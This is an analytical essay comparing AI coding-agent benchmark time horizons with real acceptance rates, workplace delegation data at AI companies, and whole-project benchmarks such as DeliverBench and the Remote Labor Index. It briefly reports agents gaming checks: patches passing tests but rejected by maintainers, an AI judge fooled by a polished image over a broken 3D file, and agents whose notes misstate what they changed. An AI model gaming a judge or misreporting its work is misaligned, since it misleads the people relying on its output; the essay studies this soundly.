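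The study provides much weaker evidence about changes in the gap between test scores and acceptance rates than about the gap's size. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gap is growing, shrinking or staying the same.

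Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI, some tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes because they checked for details that the task had never specified. Software engineers screened the problems for this when OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024, but they missed some. In another post on coding evaluations, OpenAI explains that these faults arise because people wrote the issues and patches while working together, often through long exchanges, so the description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. In METR's smaller check of patches that had failed the tests, the maintainers found a valid fix for only one of the 27 issues. In that sample, at least, false passes were a much bigger problem than false failures.

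### How acceptance changes a horizon

An acceptance rate can be turned into a horizon for work that people would actually accept. If p(t) is the chance of passing the tests on a task of length t, and a is the share of passing work that reviewers accept, then

chance of accepted work = a × p(t)

For this to equal 50%, p(t) has to equal 0.5/a. With the 40-hour horizon and the success curve from the earlier example, and an acceptance rate that is the same at every length, the results are:

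| Share of passing work accepted | Horizon for accepted work | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 hours | none |
| 90% | 31 hours | 1.3 months |
| 80% | 22 hours | 3.1 months |
| 70% | 14 hours | 5.5 months |
| 60% | 6 hours | 9.7 months |
| 50% | none | the horizon never arrives |

At an acceptance rate of 50%, even an agent that passes every test produces acceptable work only half the time, so getting better at passing tests cannot raise success above that level. METR's adjusted averages for the 2024 and 2025 models imply an acceptance rate between 50 and 60%, a range where small changes in the rate greatly change the time horizon. Newer models may well have a higher rate.

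The acceptance rate probably isn't the same at every task length either. The human patches in the SWE-bench sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in METR's 2025 study, where reviewers accepted none of the 15 patches they checked. METR warns against a strict comparison, and the 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a fault. But ignoring that fault would not have made any of the patches acceptable, because each had at least three faults. If acceptance falls as patches get bigger, the horizon for accepted work is shorter than in the table and may grow more slowly than the published one.

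### Costlier tasks and judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, which goes beyond code review, Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on other tasks of the same length, but that the doubling times are similar. METR had already seen this pattern with messier tasks, where agents performed worse but did not clearly improve more slowly.

Work that depends on judgment is harder to place on the chart. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". The same article reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These statements are hard to reconcile,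 since a design above the bar should have some use. Still, the models improved substantially within a year. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A likely reason for the weakness is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run code, but much harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI found that progress recently sped up on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

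Ratings are also harder to extrapolate. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, so nobody can say how many doublings it represents or when the next step will come. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR found a lower level of performance but an unchanged pace of progress on messy and costly tasks, and a forecaster can't assume the same pattern for hard-to-verify work.

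### Which properties make a task hard

A 2026 analysis of METR's data looked for properties that would show in advance which tasks agents will fail. GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the same tools as an agent attempting it, and answered about 25 yes-or-no questions. These included whether the solver could easily check its own score, whether known approaches would be enough, and whether the task resembled what companies train models on.

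The analysis then compared these answers with how far four recent models' success rates were above or below the time-horizon curve's predictions. For example, if the curve predicts a 50% success rate on a task and a model succeeds 80% of the time, the task is 30 percentage points easier for that model than its length suggests.

The results were mostly null. Before running the full analysis, the author picked the three properties that seemed most promising, each a combination of simpler ones such as being easy to check and needing no new ideas. Their effects were small, and one was in the opposite of the expected direction. Only one property in the wider set, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures.

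Such properties may still matter. Every task in the suite is a software task that a program can score, so the data include hardly any work that needs judgment to compare with checkable work. Errors in the human times and in GPT-5.4's answers could also hide a real effect. METR's earlier messiness scores did predict success, but they used other features and older models. For now, an employer can't reliably predict where an agent will fail from a checklist of task properties, and will learn more by examining the agent's output.

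### Whether prompting or training would fix the faults

The main reply to METR's results comes from METR itself, which thinks better prompts could probably solve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. It doesn't claim that agents lack the ability to pass a maintainer's review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer whose patch lacks documentation gets a comment and adds it. An agent could also revise its patch after feedback, or a second agent could review the patch first.

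This is quite persuasive for formatting and documentation. Mature projects mostly write down their conventions, and code quality improved between two Claude models a few months apart, which suggests that training helps too. METR adds that AI judges could supply the training signal for work that no test can score, if their ratings are good enough. It also thinks today's standards are somewhat unlikely to matter less once AI does most of the programming, because large projects benefit from readable and well-tested code whoever writes it.

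Prompts, reviewing agents and training against a judge are less likely to fix a patch that doesn't solve the problem than one that only lacks documentation. A prompt can remind an agent to update the documentation, but a general instruction to be correct adds little. A reviewing agent helps only if it notices what the first one missed, and two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. Training against a judge also creates a new test to pass, and an agent may learn to score higher on it without doing better work.

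It also matters who supplies the missing instructions and how often. Writing a page of conventions once is little work for a maintainer when spread over hundreds of patches, but if someone has to explain for every patch what the customer wanted, a person is still doing the glue work. Rerunning the agent on issues it hasn't seen, with the written conventions and a review pass, would show which is the case.

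### How to audit passed runs

Suppose the online shop has tried an agent on 200 past issues, and the agent's patches passed the tests on 120 of them. The shop can use the method from METR's maintainer study to find out how many of those 120 patches it could use.

The organization draws 50 of the patches that passed the tests at random and mixes them with 50 changes that its own developers wrote and the team accepted in the past year. The reviewers should be people who maintain that code, and they shouldn't know who wrote each patch. They accept each patch or ask for changes, as they would on an ordinary day.

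If reviewers accept 28 of the agent's 50 patches (56%) and 40 of the 50 human ones (80%), dividing the first rate by the second gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 70%. The agent's success rate is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, rather than the 60% measured by the tests. With samples of this size, the adjusted acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. In the earlier table, the low end of that range corresponds to no horizon and the high end to a horizon of 31 hours. Four times as many reviews would halve the uncertainty.

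The shop should also have reviewers look at 20 of the 80 failures, in case its tests are too strict. If they would accept two of the 20, the agent's estimated success rate rises by about four percentage points.

Reviewers can report more than whether they would accept a patch. METR also asked its maintainers why they rejected each patch, how close it was to mergeable, how long the review took and how long they would need to write a proper patch from scratch. If many patches are rejected over formatting, the shop needs better instructions for the agent; if many break refunds, it needs better tests or a different agent. If a patch takes 15 minutes to review and 20 to repair, and a developer would need 90 minutes to write it, the agent saves 55 minutes even though its work wasn't finished.

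The reviewers should sort the results by how long each issue takes to fix before anyone calculates a horizon. An overall acceptance rate of 70% might combine 90% on half-hour fixes with 50% on two-day work, and a project has more of the two-day work. Checking the accepted patches again after a month or two is also useful, because some faults are discovered only when customers request refunds.

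## How benchmark horizons compare with work assigned inside companies

The online shop's audit would cover 200 old issues. AI companies can run a much larger check because their researchers give agents tasks all day. Nobody picked those tasks to suit an evaluation. If agents succeed at them about as often as a benchmark horizon predicts, the benchmark is a good guide to ordinary work, at least at an AI company.

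### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) explains how the company finds and scores these tasks. OpenAI reviewed its researchers' sessions with coding agents and used another AI agent to classify how each task ended. It kept only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

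Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But in the last six months of the data, a person had to step in at least once after the start in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

On 18 November OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of estimated human time and reports that OpenAI had updated its method for the comparison.

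| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered more than the length of the task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. This is probably because monitoring mostly requires noticing when a number looks wrong, whereas serving code has to fit a large system that other people keep changing.

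The 75% of inference tasks that agents did not complete alone include some that an agent finished after a person helped, so Udinmwen (2026) goes too far in describing them all as failures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In March, agents completed 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. If more than half of that month's successes needed help, as in the September data, agents completed more than 26% with or without help.

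### Calculating a workplace horizon

A workplace horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which agents complete without further help half of the tasks people actually give them. The completion rate is below 50% in both bands, so estimating the horizon requires extending the trend to somewhat shorter tasks.

The geometric midpoints of the bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, about one doubling apart. In METR's logistic model, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), change by a constant amount with each doubling of task length. In October they were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.46 per doubling. The log-odds reach zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance, 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, at 2.2 hours. The same calculation gives 0.85 hours for March. The horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months.

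A line fits any two points exactly, so this calculation cannot reveal a bad fit. Small errors also change the estimate substantially. The horizon would be about one hour if the October rate for the shorter tasks were really 41%, and about three hours if it were 51%. The March figure of 0.85 hours is even less certain because it lies well outside both bands.

The slope also differs between the two months, which affects the growth rate. The next table shows the same calculation with METR's usual slope (b = 0.6) for both months, so only the level can change.

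| Method | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate line for each month | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| Same steepness in both months | 40 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes | 3.6 months |

With the same steepness, the workplace horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is also the recent pace on METR's benchmark. So these data give no good reason to think agents are improving more slowly on assigned work than on benchmark tasks.

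The best models had a benchmark horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, which is 18 times the workplace horizon of 2.2 hours. Part of this gap exists because the benchmark figure is for the best model, while OpenAI's researchers used a mix of models.

### Why the workplace figure could mislead

Researchers choose what to delegate and presumably keep the work they expect an agent to fail at, so agents would have a lower success rate across all of the researchers' work than on the delegated tasks. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. What researchers delegate also changes over time, and OpenAI cautions that this may account for some of the improvement. If researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

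OpenAI's researchers may also have begun assigning more ambitious tasks, which would hide progress. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These users are outside OpenAI, but the September report describes a similar move towards longer tasks inside the company.

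A shift between types of work probably can't explain the whole rise. Monitoring and serving code differ by 54 percentage points, so to raise the average by 23 points, as in the two-to-four-hour band, researchers would have had to move 43% of all their delegated tasks from serving code to monitoring. They delegated more monitoring during the year, but a change that big seems unlikely. Better choices of which tasks to delegate within each type of work could still have contributed, and OpenAI's figures don't separate that effect from the effect of better models.

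How human time is estimated may matter even more. Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers, while OpenAI's classifier uses estimated times for jobs inside one company. If those estimates describe OpenAI's own experienced staff, each hour represents more work than an hour in METR's data. On METR's repository issues, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. At those ratios, a job that takes an insider 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, and the upper figure equals the benchmark horizon.

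Those ratios are rough, and the classifier's estimates may have been for newcomers. But the factor of 18 clearly doesn't measure how much the benchmark overstates what agents can do. The workplace horizon is still the better number for a manager who plans in employees' hours, whatever the reason for the gap.

OpenAI's success criterion could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a fifth of all tasks were excluded because their outcomes were uncertain. If all of those tasks had failed, the October success rate for the shorter band would be 37% instead of 46%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 57%. An intervention also doesn't always mean that the agent needed help. A researcher may interrupt to ask for an extra chart, or impatiently step in just before the agent would have found its own mistake. But a classifier that reads a session may count work as successful that the researcher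 later threw away. Asking the people who had to use the result to score it as a whole would catch this.

### The comparison at 80% success

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that METR's chart and similar forecasts badly misrepresent what AI can do at work. Naam finds that the benchmark horizon at 80% success is 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. For AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

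All the benchmark horizons in this comparison are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by METR. The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, which Naam converts into a METR horizon. The ratios of 33 and 41 use the same models that the companies' data describe. Naam also gives the best models on 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

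An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is hard to believe. METR's 50% horizons are typically four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so the 50% horizon would be 107 to 160 hours, several times the horizon of a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November. The matched ratios imply more plausible 80% horizons of six to seven hours, and so 50% horizons of roughly 25 to 40 hours.

Even the ratio of 33 is nearly twice the ratio of 18 at 50% success, partly because success falls more slowly as tasks get longer in OpenAI's October data than on METR's curve. Extending the line through OpenAI's two bands to shorter tasks gives 80% success at 16 minutes, an eighth of the 50% horizon, which is close to Naam's figure. Noisy estimates of how long tasks take humans would flatten the line like this, because each band would include many tasks that are really shorter or longer.

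Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The line through the two bands also shows a slow rise, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, but these figures are weak evidence about progress. If success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks had reached only 30% in October, rather than 35%, the line would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. Agents that were worse at long tasks would appear to have a horizon more than twice as long. METR warns of the same problem with its own 80% horizons. To measure an 80% horizon properly, a company needs success rates for tasks that take a few minutes.

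Naam answers three objections in an addendum, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. The implausible figure of 26.7 hours seems to support that objection, but a better index would still leave a wide gap.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check this. To explain a factor of 33, however, Anthropic's agents would need to be five doublings ahead, or about 18 months at the recent pace. That would be a remarkable lead over companies whose models score about as well on benchmarks.

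The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark developers try to remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a faulty chip, or to analyse data that somebody deleted. If one assigned task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80% of all tasks, and a single mistake could bring it below 80%. Removing the impossible tasks from OpenAI's October figures would raise the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes.

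The share of impossible tasks is unknown, and one in five may be much too high. But a project forecast shouldn't simply exclude these tasks, because when an employee discovers that a task can't work, the team hears about it and changes the plan. If a success rate counts every unfixed bug as a failure, it doesn't distinguish an agent that helps the team by reporting the faulty chip from one that delays the project by spending two days rewriting good code.

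Google's 9-minute horizon comes from its documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model. A single figure at one success rate isn't enough to estimate a growth rate, and differences in method may explain the small gap between it and OpenAI's 12 minutes. The figure is useful mainly because it shows that a second company found agents far less reliable on internal work than an extrapolated benchmark suggests.

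### Anthropic's index and METR's assessment

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index measures who leads the work rather than how often it succeeds. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and organised them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were on a scale Epoch AI had proposed.

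At the top level of the scale, AI does the work with no human involvement, and none of the measured work reached that level. One level down, AI leads, completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

For whole projects, the most informative result is that after six months of very fast growth in AI-led work, there was still no category in which people could leave Claude entirely alone. The growth is harder to interpret, because a modest improvement may push many kinds of task past the same threshold at once. A Claude model also did the rating. The index doesn't record failures or group tasks by length, so nobody can calculate a workplace horizon from it.

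According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

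The published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

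Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So the assessment deserves more weight than a company's press release but less than a study that others could repeat.

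It also can't show whether benchmarks overstate agents' ability at work, because its main measurement consists of benchmark scores. It does support the claim that AI can speed up a very large, messy project, the development of the next model, while people still set the direction and check the results.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Model capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster because of AI, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

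rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each new discovery is harder than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, and Anthropic's index is a reason for caution. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led in August took people no time, they would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times faster to reach a tenfold speed-up. Claude's share may have grown by October, but that would still be hard to achieve in work where people remain closely involved.

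### How modest success rates can save a lot of time

OpenAI's low rates of unassisted success don't rule out large time savings. Suppose an agent completes a three-hour task alone 46% of the time, and a researcher spends 15 minutes briefing it and checking the result. If the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch, the average human time is 0.25 + 0.54 × 3, or 1.9 hours, and the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. If an hour of corrections is enough to fix each failed attempt, the average drops to 47 minutes and the researcher works 3.8 times as fast, even though the agent's time horizon is the same.

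According to METR's January note, turning time horizons into a research speed-up requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, perhaps from editor logs or screen recordings. An OpenAI survey of 101 people, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), gives a much rougher indication of the speed-up. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Someone who would trade ten people for six with agents values each person's work about 1.7 times as highly as before. However, the trade was hypothetical, so respondents did not have to work with the smaller team.

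Interviews in the same study suggest that research still needs human judgment. Researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. So the division of labour may already be changing, even in choosing what to try.

### From agent activity to finished software

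Companies' use of agents is growing much faster than the agents' success rate. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values that use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The median researcher's use was worth more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though some of the rise comes from a move to more expensive models. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but that total includes time spent on failed attempts, even when ten agents try the same failed approach.

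OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, although available computing power had also grown. People also post fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. Attendance has fallen at some teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents therefore seem to have replaced some of the glue work of asking colleagues for help.

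Work is easier to trace through to a product outside the AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Review and coordination are the most likely reasons that releases increase less than coding speed does. Suppose coding became 2.8 times faster and the other work needed for a release took as long as before. Releases would then rise by 30% if that other work had originally taken 64% of the time. That share is plausible, because developers of the telephone switching system spent about half of their time on work other than coding, and time spent waiting for others would add to it.

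But a bottleneck of this kind can't explain the extra code. If each release still needed the same amount of coding, developers with a full review queue would soon have little reason to write more, and activity would also rise by about 30%. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a similar argument to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic. When other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. As a commenter on Kwa's post explains, people who used to spend half their time on other work can at most double their code output, even if coding takes almost no time and they spend all their hours on the other work. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model.

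In the same model, coding activity could rise by 180% only if other work originally took no more than 36% of developers' time, but explaining the increase in releases requires a share of 64%. If both increases describe the same developers, they were doing 2.2 times as much coding activity per release as before. The true ratio may be lower, since 180% is the top of a range.

The additional activity could have several causes. Some of the code may still be waiting for review, and releases will either catch up or the backlog will keep growing. Agents may write more code for the same feature, or developers may put more features into each release. People may also try ideas that used to take too many resources to test. Another commenter on Kwa's post describes a team that can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. That team's activity would rise sharply with almost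 no increase in releases, even if no code were waiting for review.

The downloads suggest that limited demand is another cause, because faster reviewing doesn't make people want more software. People may also take time to find new programs, so downloads could rise later.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against the claim that agents flood a company with code it soon has to remove, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done. Developers told to double their output can split one change into two, and a change that adds little value may stay in the code for years because nobody has a reason to remove it.

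Twice as many pull requests also need twice as much reviewing, unless each one is smaller or reviewers spend less time on it. If a developer used to review for five hours a week, the doubling adds another five, an eighth of a 40-hour week. Reviewers can hide the problem by approving changes faster, but faults may then surface long after the study ends. OpenAI had a similar problem, over a shorter period, when it released a set of mathematical results from an internal model in October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others.

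Review and coordination probably explain part of the gap between code written and code released, but these totals can't show how much. A company could use the dates in its own records to compare how long features took to go from first edit to pull request, from pull request to approval, and from approval to release, before and after it adopted agents. If review is the bottleneck, the time from pull request to approval will have grown. If all three intervals have shrunk and releases still haven't increased, the company could check how much of the new code was meant for release.

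## How agents score on benchmarks built from whole projects

Company records show how agents perform on parts of projects that people run. To test whether an agent can carry out a whole project, an evaluator has to give it one, including information that arrives late and people who change their minds. Several benchmarks now attempt this, and they differ mainly in how much glue work they leave to the agent.

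*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) classifies delegated work by whether it ends when the agent delivers or stays open as people review it and events force changes, and by how much the agent has to find out for itself. METR's tasks end on delivery and leave the agent little to find out. Of the benchmarks below, DeliverBench has the tasks that stay open longest.

### A refinancing in thirteen subtasks

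*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 11 professional projects rebuilt from real records with help from 13 experts, such as lawyers and investment bankers. The original projects lasted weeks to months. Four are in finance, two in medicine, and one each in design, data operations, strategy, auditing and law. The benchmark's projects have 150 subtasks in total and require 111 final files.

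In one project, the agent works for a team that is arranging new loans from several lenders for a digital infrastructure business. Its thirteen subtasks fall into four stages:

1. The agent examines the company's finances, its permits and insurance, the state of its equipment, and its taxes.
2. It turns the findings into a presentation for lenders and a briefing for the investment committee, then revises the proposed terms.
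3. It puts the terms into a financial model, builds two scenarios from the model, and prepares the committee's final papers and the invitation to lenders.
4. It answers the lenders' questions, adds market valuations and assembles six files for the signing.

The agent keeps the same workspace and session throughout. Each subtask builds on files the agent wrote earlier, and nobody replaces faulty files with correct ones. If the agent forgets to update a term in the financial model, the old term goes into the scenarios and from there into the documents for the lenders. The agent can go back and fix an earlier file if it notices the mistake.

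The lenders are simulated, and their questions depend on what the agent sent them, so two agents can face different questions. Across the 11 projects, 64% of the input files reach the agent only after a project starts, in 2 to 15 batches per project.

DeliverBench therefore tests whether agents can make the parts of a project fit together after something changes and recover from outside surprises, two kinds of glue work that METR's tasks barely involve. It leaves out several other kinds. The instructions state the project's goal and divide the work into ordered subtasks, so the agent doesn't have to work these out. The agent also never has to compete for a busy reviewer's time, and the simulated clients stay within fixed roles.

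### Corrections that don't reach the calculation

In the cases that Liu and colleagues describe, the most common problem is that an agent records a change but doesn't carry it through. In a review of a manufacturer's finances, feedback lowered a payment due in 2026 from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent running GLM 5.2 wrote the new figure in its change note but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. In the interior design project, DeepSeek's agent noted that a chest of drawers would replace the dressing table, but left the dressing table in its list of current decisions. Gemini's agent reported in a closing memo that some calibration data had arrived, but its task register still listed the missing data as the reason for the delay, so whoever took over would have gone looking for data they already had.

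In the audit project, all seven agents passed the four checks on whether they had responded to one set of review comments. Four agents passed the check on whether the response had reached the other affected files, and only one passed the check on whether a reader could trace the response from file to file.

Agents sometimes recover from failures in earlier subtasks. In an investigation of a company's payments, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it failed to submit a workbook of reconciled transactions. During the third subtask, it noticed that the workbook was missing, rebuilt it with 3,327 rows, and finished with a score of 84, the best of any agent on that project. A forecast based on multiplying the success rates of the subtasks would have counted the project as a failure after the second one.

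### Stage scores and delivery scores

Each subtask gets a score from 0 to 100, judged on the information the agent had at the time. The final package gets a separate score, which covers the quality of each file, the agreement between files, and whether the recipient could use the whole package:

delivery score = 100 × (credit earned − penalties) / credit available

The score can't go below 0 or above 100, and certain fatal errors set it to zero whatever else the agent did well. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges each criterion.

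| Model | Mean subtask score | Mean delivery score | Difference | Deliveries scoring 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 | 4 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 | 4 of 11 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 | 1 of 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 | 1 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 | none |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 | none |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 | none |

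Opus 5 scored 90 or more on half of the 150 subtasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 36%. No agent scored 90 or more for the final package on any project. The highest of the 77 final package scores was 87, by Kimi K3 on the data operations project. High subtask scores didn't guarantee a high score for the final package. On the review of the manufacturer's finances, Opus 5 averaged 88 on the subtasks but scored 55 for the final package.

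The scores don't quite support attributing the difference between the two columns to poor coordination alone. If coordination were the whole problem, the agents should have done worst on the checks that compare files or judge the package. Instead, they did worst on the individual files, where the models' averages ran from 38 to 66, compared with 51 to 73 for agreement between files and 56 to 74 for the package as a whole. So most of the drop comes from inside the files. Later information may have made parts of them wrong, which would be a coordination failure like the one in the payment schedule. Or the files that go into a final package may be harder to get right than the other subtasks. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

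Eleven projects with one scored run each are too few to rank models with similar average scores. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.3 points on average, but on single projects its margin ranged from 13 points ahead to 21 points behind. Opus 5 also took 10.5 hours per project, compared with about two hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Freelance projects and paying clients

The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter standard, counting a project as a success only if a client would accept the work. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

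Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* contains 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, each with the brief, the input files and the finished work. One project is a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours per project and charged an average of $632.60. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects raise the averages. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

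Scores stayed low for months and then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs' latest leaderboard has Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 of 240 projects), GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50) and Fable 5.1 at 17.92% (43).

Larger budgets and an added review step account for some of the rise, along with better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent, acting as a demanding client, kept reviewing the work until it gave its approval or the money ran out. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. Someone would also have had to pick out the one result in six that was good enough.

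A score of 21% on the Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence than it seems that agents can't handle glue work. The benchmark excludes projects that needed direct contact with the client, so the brief is complete and never changes, and the agent gets no client feedback to use in a revision. The only glue work left is making several files agree. Of the early failures, 15% had inconsistent parts, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. But 46% of the failures involved poor quality, and 36% involved missing or unfinished pieces. A clumsily drawn ring, for example, shows a problem with 3D design that better access to the client wouldn't fix.

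The benchmark also gives a reason to be cautious about AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people accepted 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file could see that the 3D model was malformed. The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order.

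DeliverBench relies on an AI judge for every score. The judge answers narrower questions, and experts agreed with it on 93% of 478 decisions. All of those decisions concerned GPT-5.6 Sol's work on three projects, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the other six models' scores.

### Asking a simulated colleague

Neither test requires the agent to do much to find the right colleague and get what it needs from them. TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024, was an early attempt to include this kind of work. The agent works in a simulated software company, where it uses internal websites and chats with colleagues played by language models. Some tasks depend on information it can get only by asking them.

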